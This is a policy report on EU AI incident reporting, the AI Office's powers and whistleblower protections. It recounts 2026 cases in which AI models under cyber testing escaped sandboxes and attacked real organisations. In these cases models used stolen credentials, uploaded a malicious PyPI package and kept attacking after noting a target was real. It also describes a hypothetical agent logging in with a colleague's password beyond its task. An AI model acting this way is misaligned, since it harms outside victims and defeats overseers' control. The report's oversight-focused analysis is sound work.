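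In the same article, OpenAI says it will work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria for disclosure, and on ways to report such incidents to the US government. For now, its senior safety staff decide whether to make a case public. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argues that disclosure "cannot be up to OpenAI or other labs" and must become mandatory. The wiki case supports his argument, because OpenAI was free to disclose it from June onwards and did not.

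### NASA's reporting system

Most proposals for a voluntary AI channel are modelled on American aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crews.

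The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report any unsafe event or condition to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the names and send back the slip of paper that identified the reporter, so NASA keeps no record of who it was.

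The FAA also may not use the report to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, as long as the breach was inadvertent, she sent her report within ten days and she has no recent violations. The slip of paper is her proof that she sent the report. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

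NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It sends alerts to the FAA and others who can fix a hazard, publishes a monthly newsletter and keeps a public database of anonymised reports.

### Proposals for AI

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's 2025 study of reporting for general-purpose AI is a good starting point because they do not recommend one design for every purpose. They compare nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identify seven choices a lawmaker has to make: what the system is for, who reports to whom, which kinds of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

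With these choices, the EU has built a compulsory system in which companies tell their own regulator about harm that has already occurred. This is a reasonable way to hold companies responsible, but an early-warning system would need different choices on almost every point. That suggests adding a second channel instead of extending the first.

Kris Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023, proposed a voluntary channel through which the people who develop and deploy AI systems would report near misses. As in aviation, the reports would be confidential and not used to punish anyone. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from ordinary citizens. The moderator of DSEwiki would count as an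 ordinary citizen.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) models its proposal on software security rather than aviation. Outside researchers would report flaws in AI models on a standard form, developers would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules, and a shared system would pass each report to every company whose model might have the same flaw. This would help outsiders who find a weakness, but it would not have revealed a message board that only OpenAI's staff and a few thousand agents were using, unless somebody happened to search for it.

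| Channel | Who reports | What | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew | Any unsafe event or condition | NASA, which cannot punish them | Names removed; no FAA fine or suspension for most honest mistakes |
| EU aviation, voluntary stream | Anyone who perceives a hazard | Events outside the mandatory duty | Employer, national authority or EASA | Confidentiality; no retaliation by the employer |
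| Longpre and colleagues' proposal | Outside researchers | Flaws in AI models | Developers, through a shared infrastructure | Promise of no lawsuit or ban |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's employees | Misaligned behaviour | OpenAI's safety teams | Depends on OpenAI |
| Commitment 9 of the Code | Signatories | Serious incidents | AI Office | Report is not an admission of wrongdoing |

### Would NASA's bargain work for AI?

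NASA offers pilots protection from the regulator, which is harder to carry over to AI than the rest of the system. An AI researcher has no licence that the AI Office could suspend. She fears that her employer will dismiss her or sue her over confidential information, and a regulator's promise of leniency would do little to protect her from that. But developers do fear the regulator's fines, so a promise not to use voluntary reports against them would give them a real incentive to report.

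A European version might therefore need two bargains, one for companies and one for their staff. It would also need a recipient other than the AI Office, which would otherwise both receive the reports and enforce the rules, roles that NASA and the FAA divide between them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is one candidate, since it already handles confidential reports of technical weaknesses. Companies would want the promise written into law, because a statement by today's officials would not bind their successors.

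The bargain might also be too generous. If voluntary reports protected developers from fines, a developer could report every reckless test on the day it went wrong and then claim immunity. NASA's system excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate breaches, and an AI version would need similar exceptions. Serious incidents would still fall under Article 55.

Anonymity is harder to protect. Hundreds of airlines fly in Europe, so a report about a confusing chart could come from thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. If a public summary mentioned thousands of agents on an old German wiki, specialists would quickly guess the company, and its managers might guess the employee if only six people had worked on the test. Confidentiality can still protect the employee where anonymity fails. NASA, for example, knows who its reporters are until it returns the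 identification slip. The recipient could also wait to publish a summary until it had similar reports from several developers, although that would delay the warning to other developers. Losing anonymity matters less to a company if it is sure the report will not lead to a fine.

There is also no agreed list of events that come before an AI disaster. Aviation's lists came from decades of accidents, and AI has had few comparable ones. A voluntary stream does not need a list, since its purpose is to collect events that nobody thought to list. The cases of 2026 would already supply some entries for a mandatory list: an agent reaches a network that its developer had closed to it, writes to a stranger's system, uses credentials that nobody gave it, or alters the record of its own actions. An engineer can recognise each of these without judging how bad the outcome might have been. The list would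 need thresholds, or every unrequested file upload would count. Some entries would turn out to be useless, and the list would need revising, as the Commission's aviation rules have.

Details of a successful escape could help attackers or end up in the training data of future models. The researchers published their data on the wiki, including the agents' tips to one another, so that others could check it. A reporting channel would not need to publish such data. EU aviation keeps its central repository closed to the public, and the EU's highest court has accepted strict secrecy for occurrence reports. Theft is a more serious worry, because a database of working escapes from several leading developers would be a very attractive target. To reduce that risk, reports could describe only the type of weakness and its effect, while the company kept the working details and showed them to officials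 on request.

Finally, the reports might overwhelm a small office. If six developers each sent ten reports a week, or 3,120 a year, and each report took an official half a day, the work would occupy about seven people full time. That is manageable, but only if companies report causes instead of single actions. The wiki case would then produce one report about a failed restriction instead of 18,000 about posts, and the 27 edited summaries would also produce one. Europe's aviation analysts recommended grouped reports for harmless jamming only after the paperwork had piled up, but an AI channel could group reports from the start. Officials would still have to watch for companies that group too much together, because the one edited summary in which a model hid something new could be overlooked among 26 familiar ones.

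## What the AI Office does with reports: the shared testing fault of summer 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of outside organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The companies disclosed their cases on four different dates between 30 July and 18 September. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for security risks. The AI Office should receive reports from every developer of a model with systemic risk, so it is well placed to notice a shared cause like this one. The AI Act gives it strong powers over a developer that reports an incident, but does not require it to compare reports or to warn other developers.

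### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic found its intrusions because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching its old test records on 23 July for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been offline. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, and by 24 July it had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it had trouble reaching one of them.

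The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access. In fact the machines were online, and three models got out in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose domain name matched the fictional target's. In four runs it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually noted that the system was real, and the attack continued.
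- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further in.
- An internal research model could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

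Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a real website, again because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name. Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an outside service, and that Meta had learned this from Irregular.

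Google's intrusions happened in May, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the Gemini model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in two others. It stopped each time after it identified the company as real.

| Developer | Intrusions | How it learned of them | Public disclosure |
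|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Earliest in April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Date not public | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Date not public | Irregular told it, date not public | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular alerted it in late July | 18 September |

Google's account differs slightly from the second-to-last column. The Brussels Times article *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports that Google says it detected the incidents itself in July. Both versions can be true if Irregular's alert prompted Google to search its records.

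According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google said the hacks had not warranted public disclosure because they caused no harm, and compared them to a "bug bounty" programme. The comparison is weak because in a bug bounty a company invites outsiders to look for weaknesses in its systems, and none of the three companies had invited Gemini.

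### One fault or several?

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August before Google's disclosure, traces the public cases to a single test scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The engineers had chosen a company name they believed to be fictional, but it matched a little-known real domain. Most models attacked the addresses they were given inside the simulation, but a few attacked the real site, in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and usually after hundreds of steps.

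This explains only some of the intrusions. Anthropic says its three cases came from three different scenarios, and a matching company name played no part in the PyPI case or the scan of 9,000 targets. The open internet connection is therefore the common fault, and the matching name is a second fault in one scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident."

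It is also unclear why the machines were online. OpenAI and Meta blame a misconfiguration, while Anthropic describes both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with its contractor. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on how to run evaluations that typically have internet access. If somebody chose a wrong setting, Irregular needs better checks, but if the customers and the contractor had different ideas about the test, they need to agree on the setup in writing. Anthropic and OpenAI say the models had been told they were offline, which suggests a misunderstanding shared by several customers, but an outsider would need the test documents to confirm it.

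Even the number of victims is uncertain. The four disclosures describe eight intrusions, counting each affected organisation once per developer (three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta). But Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain, so the same company probably appears in more than one disclosure. Only someone with all the reports could produce a reliable total.

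A case at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looks similar but had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cyber evaluation that started on 25 July. Three days later, its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Claude Mythos 5 was also involved.

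In one of the two OpenAI events, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. Neither developer could have reconstructed this from its own records alone. An analyst comparing the reports would need to treat this case separately from Irregular's, because checking that all test machines were offline would not have helped in a test that was meant to be online.

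### Would a central repository have shown the cause earlier?

A repository probably would not have revealed the fault in April or May, because nobody had noticed it. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and that the two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package automatically, but PyPI would have had little reason to suspect that it came from an AI evaluation.

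The test records contained evidence of the fault. Opus 4.7 had written that it was attacking a real system, and Gemini had stopped because it recognised real companies. A central database cannot make up for a failure to read such records. Irregular argues that existing monitoring tools flag almost everything in a hacking test, because the logs are full of suspicious activity by design. That is a fair point, but simply trying to reach an outside website from the test machines would have exposed the connection before any model used it. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

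A repository that also took reports of less serious events might have helped in June. In late May, OpenAI staff had seen models reach the open internet from a sandbox. Anthropic needed two days to find its own intrusions once it looked. If OpenAI had reported what its staff saw by 4 June, and an authority had advised every developer two weeks later to check whether its supposedly offline tests could reach the internet, Anthropic could have found its intrusions by about 20 June, more than a month earlier than it did. This would have been too late to prevent the intrusions of April and May. Whether it would have prevented any others depends on dates that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have not published.

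After 27 July, Irregular itself did some of what a repository would do. A spokesperson said it had told all the relevant developers in late July, so a central authority could hardly have warned them faster. Irregular's competitors, developers who used other contractors, and the public did not have the information. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that they "do not establish an industry pattern". That was a reasonable conclusion from the public evidence, but Irregular already knew that its tests had affected more than one developer.

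The AI Office could have seen the pattern by early August if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three of the four companies that had signed the Code, had treated their cases as serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's five-day limit, Anthropic's report would have been due on 29 July, OpenAI's on 3 August and Google's by about 5 August. Each should have mentioned Irregular in its description of what happened. Meta has not signed the Code, so its only deadline was the Act's "without undue delay".

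It isn't known whether the office received all of these reports. According to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of incidents. OpenAI's notice could have concerned only Hugging Face, however. A Google spokesperson said the company had "notified authorities" but did not say which, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google may have concluded that its breaches were not serious, since the model had stopped. In that case the Code would not have required it to send the AI Office a report to compare with the others.

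Irregular has no reporting duty because it develops no general-purpose model. Article 55 therefore does not apply to it, and it cannot have a signatory's obligations under the Code. In aviation, a firm that services several airlines' aircraft must report certain defects itself, so the authority hears about a shared fault from the company that caused it as well as from its customers.

### What the AI Office may do with a report

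The AI Office exercises several powers over developers of general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf under the AI Act. The first is the power to request information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can require a developer to hand over documents and any further information needed to show compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

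If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so, but it must first consult the member states' AI Board. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the office can request measures under Article 93 to reduce the risk. In an extreme case, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

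These powers apply to developers and their models, so they fit the Irregular case poorly. The office can ask Anthropic for its correspondence with the contractor, but Article 91 does not let it send the contractor a request directly. Withdrawing Gemini from the European market would not have taken Irregular's machines offline. The most useful response would have been to ask every developer to say who had tested its environments and how.

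Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, may also send the office a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. The panel is the closest the Act comes to an independent analyst, but it can only warn about what its members know, and the Act does not entitle them to a copy of each incident report.

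Information can also be shared with other authorities. Article 55 provides for reports to reach national authorities "as appropriate". Under Article 75, a national authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside it may ask the AI Office for help. The office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Commission may also exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The victims of a test by an Israeli contractor for an American developer may well be outside Europe, so these agreements could matter as much as sharing within the EU.

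The AI Office handles reports under Article 78, which requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, security interests and the conduct of investigations. The article also provides that these confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and issue warnings. The AI Office can therefore lawfully tell developers about a hazard, as long as it is careful about what it reveals.

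The Commission also wants to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise, reports that it is building secure test environments and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The British institute's experience shows that a government laboratory can also lose control of a test. If a model broke out of the Commission's environment, its developer might have to report the incident to the office that ran the test.

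### What the office does not have to do

The Act and the Code set out in detail what a company must tell the AI Office, but they contain almost nothing about what the office must do for that company in return, or for other companies.

| Task | What the rules provide |
|---|---|
| Analyse incident reports together | No specific duty. The Commission's 2024 decision setting up the office gives it the general task of monitoring unforeseen risks from general-purpose models |
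| Warn other developers | No duty. Article 78 permits warnings |
| Reply to the company that reported | No duty and no deadline |
| Publish totals or anonymised cases | No duty |

The AI Office's general task of monitoring unforeseen risks gives it good reason to compare reports, and a competent official who saw "Irregular" in three of them within a week would surely do so. But the office has no duty to compare them, so the practice could lapse when officials leave or priorities change, and a developer that received no warning would have no grounds to complain of a neglected duty. EU aviation law, by contrast, requires the Commission, EASA and national authorities to analyse the central repository jointly.

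The Code cannot fill this gap, because it contains commitments by companies, not by the office. If a signatory uses its report to suggest warning other users, the office can ignore the suggestion without explaining why.

The rules go slightly further for high-risk systems, because Article 73 requires national authorities to notify the Commission of serious incidents. Providers still have no right to hear what the Commission learned from other providers' reports.

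### Other routes for the information

The Signatory Taskforce exists to help apply the Code coherently and has no obligation to discuss incidents, even when developers share a fault, although the AI Office chairs it and three of the four developers belong to it. Meta, the fourth, is not a signatory and would not take part. A company might also hesitate to describe a serious incident in front of its competitors and the regulator.

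Industry has its own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That year they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The channel suits the Irregular case well because all four developers were members. But sharing is voluntary, smaller European developers are not members, and outsiders can't tell what members shared in July.

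Two sources of information on AI incidents are open to everyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. In 2025, the OECD also published a common reporting framework, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries could compare cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from the public. Editors review them and link them to press coverage.

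Both help people find out what kinds of harm AI has caused, but they depend heavily on events that are already public. Google's intrusions in May could not have appeared there until September unless somebody leaked them. Some people keep simpler lists. On 5 August, Willison (2026) wrote that he had created an "accidental-cyberattacks" tag on his blog "to keep track of them all".

Published investigations contain the most detail. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach, and said the security firm CrowdStrike had also helped check what the models had done. Anthropic said on 30 July that it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts. It also promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI case within a week.

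The developers choose the investigators and the timing, and their conclusions can change. In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. In a later statement quoted by eSecurity Planet, it described a failure of operational security and "two alignment issues": motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Another developer that read only the July version might have fixed its test environments without changing its models. A central body would be more likely to notice the revision and pass it on.

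Critics found Irregular's report much less useful. It gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the corrective measures, and Woodward said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The Record contrasts this with the British institute, which named the models, counted the events, said when it detected them and promised an independent review.

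Irregular had also timed its report to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until weeks later. Irregular may have left Google out because Google had not yet commented publicly, which would be understandable for a contractor. But the omission meant that readers in August could not know that a fourth developer had the same problem.

### The first requests for information

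The Commission first used its new powers at the end of August 2026. Mondaq dates the requests for information to 29 August, a Saturday. In Euractiv's late-August article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Virkkunen said that the Commission had used the powers that week. She also wrote about them on LinkedIn that weekend. Most likely the requests went out in the last days of August, and 29 August is either when the final ones were sent or when the news became widely known.

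The requests covered the safety and security of models, including external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, as well as copyright and summaries of training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that more than 30 companies received requests in all. Mondaq counts more than 30 for the copyright group alone, and says that the Commission has not named the companies that received safety questions. The figure of 30 is therefore poor evidence of how many developers had to explain their testing.

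In October it became clearer that the incidents had played a part. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's three intrusions. Virkkunen described requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The August safety requests covered the same subjects, so she was probably referring to those and not to a second round.

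Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gives a different sequence. It says the office sent the requests on the advice of the scientific panel, which Virkkunen had convened on 9 October. That would be hard to reconcile with requests sent in August, unless the panel had advised the office earlier or the office wrote to the two companies again. At the meeting, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and the independent organisations that evaluate models. Her list is the best public sign that somebody in Brussels is looking at the cases together, although newspapers had already reported all of them.

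Strictly speaking, the requests are a preliminary step that obliges a company to answer without accusing it of anything, although Punto Informatico and Constantin both call them an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) rightly calls the matter a test, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still argue that the Act does not cover models in testing. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had published neither the companies' answers nor any conclusions from them, and no fine or formal evaluation was known.

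A request for information can produce better evidence than an incident report, because the AI Office chooses the questions and can punish a misleading answer. But it does little for other developers unless the office publishes something afterwards. If Anthropic explained in September how it had checked its contractor's network, a developer hiring the same type of contractor in October would not benefit from an unpublished answer.

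### The case for secrecy, and what a warning could contain

There are good reasons to keep most of this material confidential. Anthropic withheld its other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. By Irregular's account, the real domain lacked several common security measures, so a detailed report could have shown other intruders how to break in. A published test scenario also becomes much less useful to the company that built it if later models learn the solution in training. The office may also still be investigating. If it announced in September that a misunderstanding had caused the intrusions, a company could later use that statement against the office, even if the company's answers to its questions showed negligence.

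Leaving out the names would help little in some cases, because a notice about "three reports involving one testing contractor" would soon lead journalists to Irregular. Developers might then call borderline breaches minor to avoid reporting them, which the reporting duty gives them some room to do.

None of this would have prevented the AI Office from sending developers a short technical warning in the first week of August. It could have told them to check that their offline tests were really offline and that the names of fictional targets did not belong to real domains. The warning would not have needed to name a company, include a transcript or find anyone at fault. It would also have been safe to send before anyone had settled whether the cause was a setting or a misunderstanding, because the advice is useful in both cases. Irregular and the developers had published enough by then for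 a careful reader to work out the same advice, but an official warning would have reached companies that were not following the news closely, and the AI Office could have asked them to confirm that they had checked.

Proposals from the companies involved go partway towards this. Irregular wants clearer ways for organisations to coordinate and share information, including a framework agreed in advance for sensitive evidence such as transcripts. It also plans a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely. OpenAI has promised clearer notification procedures for incidents in tests by outside partners, and said it would bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers. These measures should help customers of the next contractor with a fault hear about it quickly, but the AI Office would get the same information only if the companies chose to include the office.

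The AI Office could wait longer before giving feedback to the public. A yearly summary that grouped incidents by cause would reveal less than a notice issued in the same week, particularly if it covered several contractors and left out cases still under investigation. It would also let outsiders check whether the office was receiving reports at all. The main difficulty would be that in a year with only four reports, even the categories could identify the companies. That would hardly matter for the cases of summer 2026, because all four developers have already named themselves.

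## An AI company employee who wants to report: the AI Office's whistleblower channel

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office learned of the incidents of 2026 from the companies themselves or from the press. An employee can also write to the office directly, and in some cases EU law protects her if she does.

Suppose an engineer works in Dublin, under an Irish contract, for a developer that has signed the Code. On Monday 5 October 2026, she reads the logs of an agent running on the company's newest public model. The agent's task was to tidy one folder of code, but it found a colleague's password in an old file, logged in to a server it had no permission to access, looked through a list of files and logged out. It changed nothing and harmed nobody. Her manager calls the behaviour a quirk of the model and keeps the agent running.

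The company probably doesn't have to report this, because the event caused none of the harms listed in the AI Act and looking at a list of files hardly counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. The engineer has no duty to report it either. But customers use the same model, and she thinks somebody outside the company should know.

### The whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page describes the users as people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the office supervises. This includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. An engineer at Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty tests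 of summer 2026, could therefore probably use the tool, although Irregular itself has no duty to report.

The engineer can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. She then gets a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask questions and she can answer without identifying herself. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) states that three dedicated staff receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which supports insiders at AI companies, gave limited advice on the channel's policies and acknowledges that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

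According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If the engineer submits her report on 5 October, she should have a receipt by 14 October, an answer on competence by 23 October and feedback by early January 2027.

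The office might ask the company for information or require it to make changes. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the tool. The EU's whistleblower law calls for member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their national authorities, but not on reports to the AI Office.

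### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also accepts complaints through two other channels. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares all three. The three channels differ most in who may use them and whether users must give their names.

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Suspected breaches of the Act and other harmful practices | Yes, if the person wishes |
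| Complaints tool, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | AI systems under the office's exclusive competence, but not Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| Downstream channel, Article 89(2) | Companies that build AI systems on another company's general-purpose model | Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to report serious incidents | No |

The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model developers. The volunteer who cleaned up after OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki could therefore use it to report an alleged breach involving an AI system, but not to complain that OpenAI had failed to report an incident. The whistleblower tool was not meant for him because he had no professional connection to the company.

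The invented firm in Ghent whose maintenance assistant deleted a water company's pump settings would be better off. Through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), it could complain that the model's developer had not reported the incident. But PPC Land notes that the developer could get access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case. A small firm whose only product runs on that developer's model might well decide not to complain.

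### When the law protects her

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive "to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". It took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. Until then, according to Pingen, confidentiality was the main safeguard, though some reports were already protected because they also concerned matters such as product safety or privacy. An OpenAI employee who wrote to the AI Office about the wiki in June 2026 would therefore have had a secure inbox but no certain protection against dismissal. AIWI argued that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product safety law, but an employee who relied on that argument would have risked losing her job if it failed.

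*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report "breaches" they learn of through their work. A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The protection also covers reports of reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur, and attempts to conceal a breach.

The duties in the Act belong to the company, so the agent's login is not itself a breach, and the engineer has to connect what she saw to one of those duties. Koivula and Koch's guide to the Act for whistleblowers, published on the Future of Life Institute's website, gives the example of an employee who reports that a model with systemic risk has inadequate cybersecurity, contrary to Article 55. The same article requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so the engineer could argue that a company that sees its agent using other people's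 passwords and does nothing is not mitigating them. The company's lawyer would reply that one harmless login is far from the large-scale harm that "systemic risk" means.

Her protection therefore depends partly on how the company reacted. If her manager had stopped the agent, changed the password and told the safety team, the company would probably have met its duties, and she would have no breach to report. Other developers could still learn a lot from the event, but she would have little legal protection if she told the AI Office about it.

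She is protected under Article 6 even if she is wrong about the breach, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the scope of the Directive. If a lawyer had told her that the manager's inaction might infringe Article 55, she would probably keep her protection even if the AI Office disagreed. Before she reports, she could also get an opinion through AIWI's service, where experts answer anonymous questions from insiders. She wouldn't have to reveal confidential information.

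The Directive also limits where she can report. She may use her employer's internal channel or go straight to an authority, and Article 6(4) gives reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office the same protection as reports to national authorities. She can normally go to the press only after an authority has failed to take appropriate action. If she reports to the AI Office on 5 October and it does not take such action, she can normally go public from early January. She can do so sooner if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would not deal with the breach effectively or would expose her to retaliation. A brief look at a list of files is unlikely to count as an imminent danger.

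Protection is even less certain for reports about unreleased models. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The same uncertainty surrounded the Hugging Face breach, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on sale. An engineer working on the next model has the weakest claim to protection, although she may be the first to see dangerous behaviour.

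### What the protection includes

If the Directive covers her, Article 19 bans almost any form of retaliation, including dismissal, denial of promotion, a bad reference and blacklisting in the industry. The company cannot rely on a non-disclosure agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, so she should send the log of the login but not the model's source code. Under Article 24, an employment contract cannot waive these rights.

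In a dispute, the employee only has to show that she reported and that she suffered a disadvantage. The law then presumes retaliation, and the company must prove that it had other good reasons. Regulation 376/2014 has no such presumption, but the Directive fills gaps in the aviation rules when someone reports a breach, so a captain who reported that his airline was breaking the limits on flying hours could probably rely on the presumption too.

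If the engineer reported anonymously, she can use the presumption only by proving that she made the report. The messages in her secure inbox should help with this, but she would have to give up her anonymity to use them. If the company identifies her anyway, for example because only three people had read the log, she keeps her protection under Article 6(3).

Each member state has to write the Directive into its own law, so an Irish court would apply Irish rules to her. According to Koivula and Koch, the Commission found in 2024 that several member states had to improve their laws, including on retaliation.

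### Colleagues outside the EU

Many of the people who build the leading models work in California. An engineer there can use the tool, but AIWI notes that EU law would not protect her from retaliation. The AI Office could keep her name secret, but if her employer found out that she had reported, it could dismiss her without breaking the Directive.

Whether a person is covered depends on more than where they work. According to Koivula and Koch, people who work outside the EU under an EU employment contract are covered, as are people who work in the EU under a foreign contract. AIWI is more cautious and mentions only people whose contracts are governed by EU law. An American seconded to Dublin should therefore get advice before reporting.

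American law may help. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, protects whistleblowers whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders. AIWI points out that this requires a separate procedure. The SEC's protection would probably not help with the agent's login unless the company had told investors that its agents could not do such things.

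### Measure 8.3 of the Code

Signatories have also committed, under Measure 8.3, to promote a healthy risk culture and ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026). The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that staff use and that lead to action, and not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

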